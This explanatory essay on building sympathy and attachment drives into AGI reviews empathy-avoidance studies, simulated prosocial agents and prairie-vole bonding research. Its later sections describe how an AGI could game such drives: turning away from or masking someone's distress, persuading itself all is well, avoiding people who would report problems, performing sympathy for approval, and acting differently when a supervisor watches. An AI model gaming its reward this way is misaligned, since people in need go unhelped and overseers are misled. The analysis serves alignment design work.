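In three studies, people avoided empathizing with happy faces about as much as with angry or sad ones, which suggests that they weren't only avoiding secondhand pain. Participants rated empathy as more effortful than detachment and felt less successful at it. The researchers then told some people that they were better at empathizing than 95% of others, and told a comparison group that they were only average. In one study, the first group chose empathy 48% of the time, compared with 22% in the comparison group. In a second study, the figures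 were 51% and 33%.

Sympathy Reward alone doesn't easily explain why people would avoid empathizing with happy strangers, since another person's happiness should be rewarding. The reward from a stranger's photograph may be too small to justify the effort. Some of what looks like avoidance of suffering would then be laziness, which an AGI might not share unless its designers made it save computation.

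The task is also far from everyday life. Naming a stranger's feelings from a photograph is guesswork, and it doesn't help the person in the picture. In *Caring Is Costly* (2022), Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht later gave people similar choices about compassion, or warm concern for someone. People avoided that too, but less so for those close to them. When appeals for help were richer and more immersive, people showed no preference for staying detached over feeling compassion. So the avoidance extends beyond the original task, but its strength depends on who needs help and how their need is presented.

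### Why anyone keeps looking

Byrnes finds it unsurprising that people sometimes look away from suffering. He finds it more puzzling that they ever keep looking, and he suggests several forces that hold their attention.

Byrnes suggests that involuntary attention is part of the reason people don't always avoid thinking about someone else's suffering, though he doesn't test this. People can't decide to stop noticing a toothache, and a worry about an overdue bill keeps coming back even when they would rather think about dinner. If Paul's illness makes Karen anxious, it may also keep returning to her mind, so changing the subject brings no lasting relief. The escape experiment suggests that this effect is weak with strangers, since nine of the eleven women who had little in common with Elaine and could leave did so right after watching her suffer. Anxiety also doesn't ensure that people help,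 because they can try to calm it with a drink or by working late. Programmers could let strong distress override an AGI's choice of what to think about, but they would have to prevent it from getting stuck on problems it couldn't solve.

Approval is another force. People enjoy imagining themselves as obviously compassionate because others would admire that. Byrnes also uses approval to explain why people often feel better after helping than they did before they noticed the problem. Relief alone would only return them to how they felt before.

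But the wish to look compassionate can also keep people away from suffering. The blogger Jai jokingly coined the name "Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics" for the habit of blaming anyone who deals with a problem without completely solving it. Byrnes thinks the habit comes from how we learn who our friends are. If Alice is abroad and doesn't know that Bob is suffering, people can infer little about her from her failure to help. If she chats with him cheerfully and then leaves, she seems callous. Alice can therefore protect her reputation by never meeting Bob. This may be why the collectors' direct appeal both raised more donations and sent customers to the other door. Similarly, many people asked to divide some money with another player in laboratory games will pay to leave the game.

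The drive for approval also rewards showing sympathy. Byrnes writes that Alice can get credit without solving Bob's problem by sobbing on television that she wishes she could do more. An AGI with drives for both approval and empathy might learn to sound heartbroken by complaints it had done little to resolve.

Byrnes also mentions love, and a general drive to think about people and spend time with them. These make a friend's company rewarding even when the friend is miserable, so walking away means giving up that reward. Batson and Shaw argue that attachment also makes people more likely to imagine how the other person is affected, and strengthens the concern they then feel. This is the best supported of Byrnes's suggestions, because Scheffer and colleagues found that participants showed less avoidance toward people they were close to. But love can also make suffering harder to watch, and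 some people put off visiting a dying parent for that reason. People also love only a small number of others, whereas an AGI might serve millions, nearly all of them strangers to it.

### When distress is too much

A stronger sympathy drive may not lead to more help. Byrnes explains why by comparing suffering to litter. Someone bothered by one piece of trash in a park may pick it up, but if a whole dumpster has spilled across the grass, the same person will probably go and sit somewhere else.

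A simple calculation shows when this happens. Write D for Karen's distress, h for the share of it that helping would remove, l for the share that leaving would remove, and c for the extra cost of helping. If she cares only about her own distress, she helps when

D × (h − l) > c.

Suppose helping would remove 90% of her distress, leaving would remove 50%, and the extra burden of helping is equivalent to 3 units of distress. If her distress is 4, helping would remove only 1.6 units more than leaving, so she doesn't help. If it is 10, helping would remove 4 more, so she helps. Now suppose Paul's condition becomes hopeless and her distress rises to 50, but helping would remove at most 10% of it. Leaving would then remove at least 20 units more than helping, so she leaves. More distress leads to more help only while helping is the better way to relieve it. Severe suffering often comes from problems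 that one person can't fix, and in those cases more distress makes leaving more attractive.

Empathic concern adds something that leaving can't provide. If B is the benefit to Paul and w is how much Karen cares about it for his sake, she helps when

D × (h − l) + w × B > c.

Concern could keep her at his bedside even when she can offer only a little comfort. But in the hopeless case, she stays only if w × B exceeds 23, so enough distress can drive away someone who cares. A person who feels neither distress nor concern has no reason to help.

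Large disasters may produce a similar retreat. Psychologists speak of a "collapse of compassion" when a tragedy with many victims moves people less than one with few. People may naturally respond with more emotion to individuals than to groups. They may also hold back their feelings because they fear what compassion for so many would demand of them.

Distress can also be strong without producing any concern. A reader of Byrnes's posts told him that she occasionally feels awful because her girlfriend feels awful, but that this never becomes a real urge to help and often turns into irritation. This is one person's account of herself, but it fits Batson's distinction between distress and concern.

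The neuroscientists Tania Singer and Olga Klimecki found that training can shift people from sharing others' distress to feeling compassion. In an experiment published in 2014, their group first trained volunteers in empathy by having them practice sharing other people's suffering. When the volunteers then watched videos of people in distress, they felt worse than before. The same volunteers next trained in compassion by meditating on warm and kind wishes toward others. Their negative feelings returned to about the original level and their positive feelings increased, although the videos still showed suffering. Brain scans showed that the two kinds of training affected different networks. In related work, people trained in compassion became more helpful in a computer game than people who trained their memory.

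In the formula, compassion training seems to reduce D without reducing w, but the evidence is limited. Everyone did the empathy training first, so the order may have affected the results, and volunteers who have just practiced kindness may report the feelings they think they should have. People who have had the training may still choose not to use it, since Scheffer and colleagues' participants avoided compassion for strangers and rated it more taxing than empathy.

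Still, the result suggests that a designer shouldn't rely on punishing an AGI whenever someone suffers. Rewarding it only for other people's happiness would remove its reason to flee, but it might spend its time with people who were already happy. Rewarding it for feeling warmly toward people in need would keep it near them, but it would lose that reward when they recovered. The reward would have to depend on whether those people got better, even after the AGI had stopped thinking about them.

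## Simulated agents given a share in others' distress

Researchers have given simple agents in small simulated worlds a crude form of sympathy by directly lowering an agent's reward when another agent is in trouble. Many of these agents learned to help, or at least to do less harm. But none had to choose between helping and leaving, as Batson's volunteers did.

### Trading places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) based the agent in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* on the golden rule. The agent uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each available action will bring. To account for another creature, the program swaps the agent's position with the creature's in an imagined copy of the scene and estimates how much reward the agent could expect there.

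Write r for the reward that has just arrived, γ for the discount factor, and V for the reward the agent expects from a situation if it acts as well as it can. The value of an action is then

β × [r + γ × V(situation)] + (1 − β) × γ × V(situation with places swapped).

The parameter β sets how selfish the agent is. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary learner, and at β = 0 it considers only its estimate of the other's reward.

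In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed robot stops working, and a harmed cat disappears. Since the cat is the only danger in the room, a selfish robot benefits from getting rid of it.

Some invented numbers show how β changes this. Suppose the robot expects to earn another 50 points with the cat around and 60 without it. It values the cat's position at 50 if it avoids the cat and at 0 if it hits it. If we ignore the discount, avoiding the cat is worth 50 at any β, and hitting it is worth 60β. The robot therefore avoids the cat as long as β is below about 0.83.

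As this suggests, the less selfish real robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and at first survived for fewer steps, but they eventually learned to survive without hurting it. A robot that lost 100 points for every harmed cat also did less harm, but its programmers had to think of the cat in advance, whereas the empathic robot only had to learn that collisions were bad for itself.

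In another test, the robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. A collector's first battery is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot with five batteries therefore gains only 0.5 from a sixth, while a human with none would gain 1. Robots with β = 0.5 divided the batteries most equally, and robots with β = 0.25 took fewer than the human did.

These demonstrations were small, with five runs for each setting. The method also assumes that other creatures like and dislike the same things as the robot. This is reasonable for violent collisions, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that plugging into the wall may be rewarding for a robot and would not be for a cat.

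### Sharing a partner's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, gave their agents bodily needs. Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its energy within safe limits. Each agent has an energy level and a drive, D, which grows as the energy moves away from the desired level. Its reward is

k × (D before − D after),

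where k is a constant. It gains when its need shrinks and loses when its need grows.

The simplest of their worlds imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. An agent called the Possessor has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to a Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

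Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. One had only its own drive. Another could also observe the Partner's energy. A third could not observe it, but had a coupled drive,

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner),

and the last had both the observation and the coupling. In this world, an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. A coupled Possessor therefore lowers its drive by about 2.9 when it eats while hungry, and by about 1.5 when it feeds a hungry Partner. It has reason to look after itself first and the Partner next.

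Only the coupled Possessors learned to keep both agents fed. The others rarely passed food, even when they could observe that the Partner was hungry. Coupled Possessors that couldn't observe the Partner's energy gave it more food than it needed, while those that could were more likely to pass food at the right time.

That result is partly built into the design. Eating was always the best choice for the Possessor's own energy, so an uncoupled Possessor had nothing to gain from what it knew about the Partner. A person who doesn't care about a neighbor might still help in the hope of a favor later, but this Partner could never return one.

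A later test is more informative because the agents could return each other's help. Two agents moved around an open field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. They still learned to rescue each other only when their drives were coupled. The same was true in a corridor where the Possessor had to carry food from one end to a Partner trapped at the other.

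The reward formula also removes one way of gaming the drive. A Possessor might let its Partner go hungry for the reward of feeding it, like the assistant that lets small things break so that it can fix them. But when the Partner's hunger raises D, the Possessor loses exactly as much reward as it later gains by bringing D back down. Because the loss comes first, discounting makes the net reward slightly negative.

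Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with a hand-written controller that doesn't learn, so that every step in its decisions is open to inspection. The controller plans ahead and scores only its own predicted internal state, which includes

own distress + λ × partner's distress.

In a one-step version, an agent with an energy of 0.55 has one item of food, and its partner has an energy of 0.20. The agent gives the food away only when λ is above about 0.91, so its partner's distress has to count almost as much as its own. At λ = 0.95, the agent finishes with 0.54 and its partner with 0.44. If the agent had eaten the food, they would have finished with 0.79 and 0.19.

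Sanyal then altered the controller to find out what the helping depended on. The helping stopped when he switched the coupling off, and also when he left it on but fed it the wrong energy level for the partner. So the agent was responding to its partner's actual need, not just to an extra number in its calculations. Sanyal also acknowledges that observation alone could not have led to helping here, because with λ = 0 the partner's state cannot affect the controller's own score.

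In a corridor like Yoshida and Man's, Sanyal also varied how fast the agents used up energy. When they used it slowly, every value of λ from 0.25 to 1 produced helping. When they used it faster, none of the values he tried did. The agent endured its share of the partner's distress because it could not escape. In the last section's calculation, someone who could leave would do so at this point.

### Working out how someone else is doing

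In most of these experiments, the agent received its partner's exact condition as an input. Nobody can supply a human being's exact condition this way, so Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, made the Possessor infer the Partner's condition. A fixed formula turned each agent's energy into a visible "emotional expression", a list of five numbers. The Possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's expression. Its coupled drive used this estimate instead of the true value.

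In the corridor, coupled agents that also took the Partner's state into account when choosing actions kept the pair alive for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average. Without coupling, agents that took the Partner's state into account managed only about 350. Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation for why coupled agents with an untrained decoder, which read expressions more or less at random, still lasted about 1,100 steps. The result is a warning that an agent can be somewhat helpful without reading anyone's feelings correctly.

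This decoder relies on both agents having the same expressions, much as Bussmann's robot relies on both creatures having the same preferences. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) tries to relax the assumption of shared preferences. It gives the example of an observer who loves chocolate, dislikes licorice and sees another person enjoying licorice. The observer can make sense of the enjoyment by imagining that the licorice is chocolate.

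The program learns such substitutions with an "imagination network", which changes the scene facing the other agent as little as possible until the learner would act in it as the other agent did in the real one. The learner then values the other agent's situation as it would value the imagined one. In one game, the learner could open a door to let the other agent collect its pellets, but lost 1 point and gained nothing by doing so. Agents with the imagination network usually opened the door. In games where they could earn points by harming the other agent, they did so less often than purely selfish agents.

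People can also look at the scene an agent imagines. If the agent had come to picture a trapped creature as comfortable, its programmers might see the mistake. But so far the pictures show colored pellets on a small grid, and a picture of what an AGI believes about someone's grief would be much harder to read.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, published this October, moved to groups of agents whose interests conflict. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies the model to what happens to the others. Roughly, it estimates what it would have earned in their place. It then adds a social term to its objective. The most benevolent version of the term is

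α × the average of the others' estimated outcomes,

where α sets how much the agent cares about them.

In a game called Escape Room, each of five agents can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if at least three agents pull a lever at the same time. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. The best possible total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and the other two escape. Ordinary learners never pull the lever and earn nothing. Agents with the benevolent term reached 17 when the term adjusted how strongly learning reinforced each action, even though they never observed anyone else's reward. But the same three agents pulled the lever every time, so they always lost points while the other two gained them.

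Mohamed and colleagues also tested an older social term, inequity aversion, which penalizes an agent for having more or less than others. Here some agents did find an unwanted way to reduce the penalty. In an apple-harvesting game, agents could fire a beam that took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. Agents that could observe the others' true rewards, and were penalized for being behind, either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. An agent can close a gap by lowering the leader's score as well as by raising its own. In a river-cleaning game, a strong penalty for being ahead led some agents to stop eating apples.

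When the agents could see only part of the map, the benevolent ones still cooperated, but the inequity-averse ones, which also used a forecast of each agent's future rewards, did not. Their estimates of current rewards were as accurate as before, but the forecast was based on a limited view and suggested gaps between agents' rewards that didn't exist. The agents had not narrowed their view to reduce their own distress.

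### Distress that nobody could escape

An agent can game a sympathy drive the way people do only if it has a way to avoid the other's distress. None of these environments provided one, so this failure was not tested.

Bussmann and colleagues computed the swapped scene even when the robot couldn't see the cat, and they acknowledge that this requires an all-knowing program. Yoshida and Man's Possessor could walk to the far end of the corridor, but the coupling was just as strong there. In their follow-up, the Possessor received the Partner's expression wherever it stood and had no action that could block it. Sanyal's agents had no such action either. Senadeera and colleagues gave the learner access to what the other agent saw and did. Mohamed and colleagues sent every agent's experiences to all the others throughout training, even when each agent had only a partial view.

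These agents were therefore like Batson's observers who had to keep watching Elaine. Many people who help in that position would leave if they could, so the agents' help is weak evidence that they would have stayed by choice.

A better test would need two scores. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small environments, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which the agent learns from a visible reward while a hidden performance function measures what the designers wanted. In one environment, a supervisor is present half the time. The agent loses points for taking a forbidden shortcut only when the supervisor is there, but the designers want it to avoid the shortcut at all times. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning agents, which became quite good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden measure wherever the two differed.

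The same method would suit Yoshida and Man's corridor. The visible reward would depend on the Partner's expression, the hidden score would depend on its actual energy, and the Possessor would have a curtain to block its view of the Partner. The effect of closing the curtain would depend on how the decoder treated a blank expression. If it treated a blank as a sign that the Partner was well fed, closing the curtain would bring the Possessor relief. If it kept the last reading until a new one arrived, closing the curtain on a hungry Partner would bring no relief. An ordinary learner would probably discover whether the curtain worked, since it is easier to use than a food supply at the other end of the corridor.

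### The robot that avoids seeing mess

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in an imaginary office-cleaning robot whose designers reward it for an environment free of messes. The robot could switch off its vision so that it never finds any, cover a mess with something it can't see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new ones.

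An AGI with a sympathy drive could use a version of each trick. It could turn its camera away from a crying child, shut the child behind a thick door, or avoid anyone likely to report that a child was crying. The shoppers who used another door to avoid the Salvation Army collectors did something close to the last of these. Covering the mess also resembles holding a photograph of a smiling person in front of a camera, except that the robot is hiding evidence of a problem rather than faking a good result.

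An agent gets relief from turning the camera away or shutting the door only if its reward depends on perceived distress, meaning the distress its senses are currently detecting. The reward can instead depend on believed distress, meaning the distress that the agent's world model currently represents as real. A cleaning robot whose reward depended on its beliefs in this way would gain nothing by covering a coffee stain, because its world model would still include the stain. Upstream generalization is one way to build such a reward, since it makes the thought of a hidden spider as punishing as the sight of one.

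Hiding from people is harder to prevent. If the robot never hears about a mess, it has no belief about the mess that could distress it. The reward could penalize the robot for avoiding someone it expects to have bad news, but only if the robot is thinking about that expectation at the time. Similarly, a person may seldom call an ailing relative without ever putting the reason into words.

A belief can also be wrong in a convenient way, and some of the simulated agents had protection against this. Yoshida and Man trained the decoder only to be accurate about the Possessor's own energy, so it wasn't rewarded for comforting readings. Mohamed and colleagues similarly prevented the social term from directly adjusting the model that estimated rewards. Programmers could do the same in an AGI by training its beliefs only on accuracy. But a brain-like AGI would also choose what to think about, and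 reward would influence that choice. It could keep going back to the evidence that someone was fine and seldom consider the rest. Its beliefs might then become less accurate even if reward never adjusted them directly.

### What each escape would cost

To compare these differences, suppose an AGI is with a man who will be in pain for ten steps unless it helps him. It loses 1 point for each step of distress that its reward function counts, and it acts to lose as few points as possible in total.

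Helping takes the agent four steps. Each step takes 1 point of effort and adds 1 point of distress, for a total of 8 points, after which the pain ends. Masking the distress, for instance by filtering his groans out of the microphone, takes 2 points of effort and one step of distress. Looking away takes half a point of effort. If the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, it can also persuade itself that all is well, which takes 1 point of effort and one step of distress.

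| | Cost if perceived distress counts | Cost if believed distress counts | Steps the man is in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Watching** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Helping** | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| **Masking the distress** | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| **Looking away** | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 |
| **Persuading itself that all is well** | 11 | 2 | 10 |

If perceived distress counts, the AGI looks away. If its only options had been watching and helping, as they in effect were in the simulations, it would have helped and appeared kind. If believed distress counts, looking away and masking become worse than doing nothing, because they take effort and the AGI still knows that the man is in pain. But it still doesn't help, because persuading itself that he isn't in pain takes an effort of only 2.

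An approval drive could change the outcome. Suppose an AGI that talks itself out of noticing distress loses 7 points when it imagines what someone it admires would think of that. Self-persuasion then loses it 9 points in total, while helping loses it 8, so helping becomes the better choice. Any penalty above 6 points would be enough. The same penalty could apply to looking away and masking, but those already lose more points than helping when believed distress counts.

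Strengthening the sympathy drive instead would not work. If the agent lost 2 points for each step of distress instead of 1, it would lose 12 points by helping and only 3 by self-persuasion. The gap would grow from 6 points to 9, too large for the same 7-point penalty to close.

More contact with the facts could make self-persuasion less attractive. The example assumes that one act of self-persuasion lasts for all ten steps. If the man's groans undid it at every third step, the AGI would have to persuade itself four times and would lose 8 in total, the same as by helping. If they undid it at every second step, the AGI would have to persuade itself five times and would lose 10, so it would help even without an imagined audience. But it would then have a reason to combine self-persuasion with looking away, so that the groans undid its self-persuasion less often.

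The example also assumes that helping always works, that the AGI knows in advance how many points it will lose under each option, and that a point lost later matters as much as a point lost now. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the AGI would lose about 6.5 points by watching and about 6.9 by helping, because most of the loss from helping comes early. It would therefore watch even if it had no means of escape.

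The least certain number is the 7-point penalty. It applies only if the AGI recognizes what it is doing, and successful self-persuasion tends to hide that. The imagined audience also exists only in the AGI's thoughts, so the AGI could persuade itself that anyone would have believed the man was fine. If that reduced the penalty to 5, self-persuasion would lose the AGI 7 points in total and again be its best option.

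## Pair-bonded voles and the possessive side of attachment

Love can keep people beside someone who is suffering, but an attachment drive also gives an agent a reason to stop the loved one from leaving and to chase off potential rivals.

Prairie voles, small rodents of the North American grasslands, form lasting pairs and drive others away. Only about 4% of mammal species form such pairs, and the prairie vole is the one that laboratories usually study. A male and a female share a nest, defend a territory and raise their pups together. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* defines a pair bond by four kinds of behavior: the animals prefer each other's company, attack strangers, mate mostly with each other, and show distress when separated.

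By that definition, hostility to outsiders is part of the bond. Guarding a mate was probably one of the benefits that led evolution to favor pair bonding, so a vole that attacks a stranger isn't gaming its drive. But a designer who copied the system to produce devotion would not want the attacks.

### How researchers measure a bond

Researchers usually measure closeness with the partner-preference test. They tether a vole's partner at one end of a three-chamber enclosure and a stranger of the partner's sex at the other. The test vole roams freely for three hours while they record how long it huddles with each. According to the review *The Neurobiology of Love and Pair Bonding from Human and Animal Perspectives*, bonded prairie voles spend more time with the partner, while meadow voles, which are not monogamous, spend little time with either animal.

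A vole might huddle with its partner because it wants to be near the partner or because it dislikes strangers, and a huddling test can't distinguish the two. In *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles*, Beery, Lopez and colleagues (2021) therefore made voles work for access to other animals. Female prairie voles worked harder to reach a familiar animal than an unfamiliar one. Males strongly preferred to huddle with familiar animals, but they worked no harder to reach them than to reach unfamiliar ones. A male's apparent devotion may therefore depend a good deal on how he reacts once a stranger is next to him.

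Researchers measure hostility with the resident-intruder test. They put an unfamiliar animal into a vole's cage and count attacks, threats and friendly contacts. If a vole attacks strangers but not its partner, they call this selective aggression.

### How a tolerant vole becomes hostile

Prairie voles that have never mated rarely attack strangers. *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, a review, reports that a male starts attacking intruders after he has lived and mated with a female for 24 hours, but remains affectionate toward her. Living with another male doesn't have this effect, nor does a short stay with a female without mating. Bonded females become aggressive too. The closely related montane vole doesn't form pair bonds or show selective aggression.

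Bonded male voles attack unfamiliar females as well as rival males, so they drive away potential mates along with competitors. *Sexual Dimorphism in Aggression* notes that attacks on females are unusual, since male mice normally don't attack them in the laboratory.

One chemical involved is vasopressin, a hormone that also carries signals in the brain. The review of vasopressin describes experiments in which adding the hormone to the anterior hypothalamus made males more aggressive and blocking it there made them less so. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, reports that blocking one type of vasopressin receptor, V1a, before mating can prevent both selective aggression and the preference for a partner.

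Dopamine also connects pair bonding and aggression. Voles need it to bond with a mate, and it acts in the nucleus accumbens, a region that helps animals learn what is rewarding. *Dopamine and opioid systems interact within the nucleus accumbens* (Resendez and colleagues, 2016) reports that bonding increases the activity of the genes for D1-like dopamine receptors and for dynorphin, a natural opioid, in this region. The D1-like receptors promote selective aggression through kappa-opioid receptors, on which dynorphin acts. *Selectivity and Sociality*, another review, adds that blocking the kappa-opioid receptors eliminates the aggression.

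In people, drugs that activate kappa-opioid receptors often cause unpleasant feelings. A bonded vole may therefore come to find strangers unpleasant in the same part of the brain where its partner's company became rewarding. We can't know what the vole feels, but Resendez and colleagues found that activating these receptors makes voles avoid other voles.

### Voles without oxytocin receptors

The best-known chemical in pair bonding is oxytocin, which the brain releases during sex, childbirth and nursing. In early experiments, infusing it into a female vole's brain led her to prefer a particular male, and adding a drug that blocked its receptor prevented this. Researchers concluded that voles needed the receptor to bond.

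In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen and colleagues (2023) edited the gene for the receptor to test whether voles need it to form attachments. They bred three lines of voles without a working receptor, and in all three, males and females still preferred their mates to strangers. The mutant parents also cared for their pups, although the mothers' nursing was somewhat impaired.

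The same laboratory then looked at how quickly bonds form. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, found that normal females preferred their partner after six hours together, and normal males after five days. Mutants showed no preference at those times, but they behaved like normal voles after one day for females and seven for males.

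Sharma and colleagues also introduced bonded voles to an unfamiliar animal of the opposite sex while the partner was away. Mutants of both sexes were friendlier to the stranger than normal voles were. This suggests that preferring a partner and rejecting strangers are separate parts of the bond, and that a vole can have much of the preference with less of the rejection. The groups were small, often about eight animals each, and the journal's editors called the evidence solid but wanted more animals.

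Another study, published in September, complicates the picture. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens while voles met partners and strangers. After five days with a female, all ten normal males preferred her to a stranger. Of nine mutant males, five preferred the partner, three preferred the stranger and one had no strong preference.

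The three males that later chose the stranger had spent more time side by side with their partner during the first half hour than the other males. Friendliness at a first meeting evidently did not lead to attachment, but Long and colleagues urge caution because the comparison involved only three males of each kind.

Their results for females conflict with the earlier ones. After six hours, the mutant females in Sharma's experiment had no preference for their partner and huddled more with strangers. In Long's, they preferred their partner as clearly as normal females did and tended to avoid the stranger. With so few animals, the difference could be due to chance, or to the brain surgery Long's voles had undergone. The evidence that mutants are friendlier to strangers is therefore stronger for males than for females.

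### Friends in a crowd

Prairie voles also form lasting friendships with animals of their own sex. Alexis Black, Annaliese Beery and colleagues studied these friendships in the mutants through three experiments, which Robert Sanders described for UC Berkeley in 2025. In the first, normal voles preferred a companion to a stranger after about 24 hours together, while mutants took up to a week.

In the second experiment, the researchers put established companions into an enclosure of connected rooms with other voles. The normal voles at first stayed near the companions they knew, then began to mingle. The mutants mixed with everyone from the start.

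In the third, voles pressed a lever to reach another animal. Normal females pressed more for a mate or a friend than for a stranger. Mutant females still pressed more for a mate, but no more for a friend than for a stranger.

The mutants were also less aggressive toward strangers and less inclined to avoid them. Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom voles are social with more than how social they are. But *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, the paper on these experiments, also reports in its abstract that the mutants found company less rewarding in general.

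These experiments suggest that reducing hostility to outsiders could make friendships harder to maintain. The mutants were more tolerant, but they lost track of their friends in a crowd. Rejecting strangers may help normal voles keep a friend, or the missing receptor may have weakened the friendship and the hostility separately. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the new work unsettles

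The mutant voles eventually bond, although the drug experiments had seemed to show that voles can't bond without oxytocin. Long and colleagues suggest that oxytocin speeds up bonding but isn't strictly necessary for it. If a vole on a receptor-blocking drug fails a preference test after one day, researchers can't tell whether it would have passed after a week.

The mutants, which never had the oxytocin receptor, might also have compensated for its absence. In The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, the neuroscientist Zoe Donaldson advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt" for this reason. Black and Beery's group found that stimulated brain tissue from the mutants released less oxytocin than normal, so the voles were probably not compensating by releasing more of the hormone. But Devanand Manoli, whose laboratory bred the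 mutants, points out that the remaining oxytocin could still act through vasopressin receptors. Oxytocin and vasopressin differ in only two of their nine amino acids.

Much of the evidence on the causes of selective aggression also comes from short-term treatments. These show that vasopressin and dopamine can increase or reduce hostility in a normal adult vole, but not that a vole that grew up without one of the receptors would be peaceful.

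Even the behavior is less uniform than the older account suggests. *Partner separation rescues pair bond-induced decreases in hypothalamic oxytocin neural densities* describes a resident-intruder test in which each vole spent 20 minutes in a new cage before a stranger of the opposite sex arrived. Only the females showed selective aggression. Males may show it only when defending a familiar home, but one modified test can't establish that.

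### From voles to people

Human couples resemble pair-bonded voles in some ways. People often prefer one partner's company and suffer when apart, and many react badly to a rival. According to the review comparing the two species, mating makes a bond easier to form in both but isn't required in either. Sanders reports that Beery sees a parallel between oxytocin's two effects in voles and its role in how people treat members of their own group and outsiders.

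This doesn't show that the same receptors produce human jealousy. Researchers can't delete a person's oxytocin receptors or put a stranger in someone's home to measure aggression. They rely mostly on questionnaires, observations of couples, and hormone studies, which can't isolate a circuit as vole experiments can. Mesa, in *Monogamous Rodents Don’t Need “Love Molecule” To Pair Up*, suggests that the mutant voles could help explain oxytocin's clinical failures.

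Human jealousy also responds to things no vole could understand, such as an unanswered message or an unfamiliar name. People can become jealous with no rival in sight because they can infer a threat and imagine losing their partner, which is an example of upstream generalization. The vole tests, by contrast, put a real stranger in front of the animal.

A jealous person may also try to control their partner. Psychologists use the term "mate guarding" for behavior that ranges from holding a partner's hand at a party to reading their messages, keeping them from their friends, and threatening or attacking them. The vole experiments measure hostility to outsiders, so they provide little evidence about attempts to control a partner. Yet this kind of possessiveness comes closest to gaming an attachment drive, because someone who cuts a partner off from friends gets more closeness without caring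 for the partner any better.

People with anxious attachment fear that those they love will abandon them, need a lot of reassurance, and tend to report more jealousy. The anxiety may not cause the jealousy, since an unfaithful partner could cause both. But Byrnes's account of learning suggests how possessive habits could develop. Suppose a man fears that his partner is losing interest, checks her phone, and finds nothing. His relief would make checking more attractive the next time he is afraid, even though it does nothing for her and may drive her away.

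### What limits possessiveness

Most people who love someone don't try to own them. Suppose Nadia wants to spend the evening with her friends, and her partner Tom could talk her out of it. Let R be what her company tonight is worth to him, and A what his best alternative evening is worth. Let H be what staying home would cost her, and w how much he cares about that. Finally, let p be the chance that his possessiveness will make her leave him, and L what losing her would cost him. He gains by keeping her at home if

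R − A > w × H + p × L.

If R is 10 and everything else is zero, he keeps her at home. Nobody has measured these quantities in real couples, but the formula makes it easier to see what each restraint does.

The first restraint is that social need can be satisfied. Some neurons drive an isolated mouse to seek company. In 2025, Liu and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified a second group, which becomes active when the mouse rejoins its companions and produces something like the feeling of having eaten enough. If human attachment works similarly, R might fall from 10 to 3 after Tom and Nadia have spent a long weekend together.

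The brain produces satiation, but circumstances affect it too. The mice needed touch to satisfy their social need, so some kinds of contact may leave the need unmet. Satiation also limits the demand for company better than it limits jealousy. The male voles that attacked strangers had just spent 24 hours with their mates, so they didn't lack company. Similarly, a man can spend all day with his partner and still resent her talking to someone else.

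Bonds with several people raise A. If Tom could have a pleasant evening with his own friends, worth 6 to him, keeping Nadia at home would gain him only 4. Human brains can form several bonds at once, and so can the brains of prairie voles, which bond with both mates and friends. But other company also has to be available, so someone who has just moved to a new city may cling to a partner because they have nobody else to spend time with.

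Attachments can also shift. The Transmitter describes unpublished work from Thomas McHugh's laboratory in Japan, in which voles watched a less favored companion press a lever that brought food to both of them. If their preferred friend didn't do the same, they changed their preference. This flexibility would make it easier for Tom to let go of a relationship, but also make him a less dependable friend.

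Concern for the other person's wishes adds the term w × H to the formula. Unlike satiation, it can restrain Tom even when he badly wants company. The term plays the same role as empathic concern does at a sickbed. This concern is part of the brain, though upbringing and culture shape it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes credits Approval Reward with helping to produce respect for other people's preferences.

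Suppose Nadia would lose 6 by staying home, and Tom gives her interests half the weight of his own. Her loss then counts as 3 to him, which is less than the 4 he would gain. He can also weaken the restraint his concern provides by persuading himself that she didn't really want to go.

Nadia's power to leave Tom is one of the circumstances. Suppose keeping her at home carries a 5% chance of ending the relationship, which would be a loss of 100 for him. That adds 5 to the right-hand side, for a total of 8, so Tom does better to let her go out. If she has no money and nowhere else to live, p may be close to zero. Tom would then keep her at home, even with the same feelings and just as much care for her.

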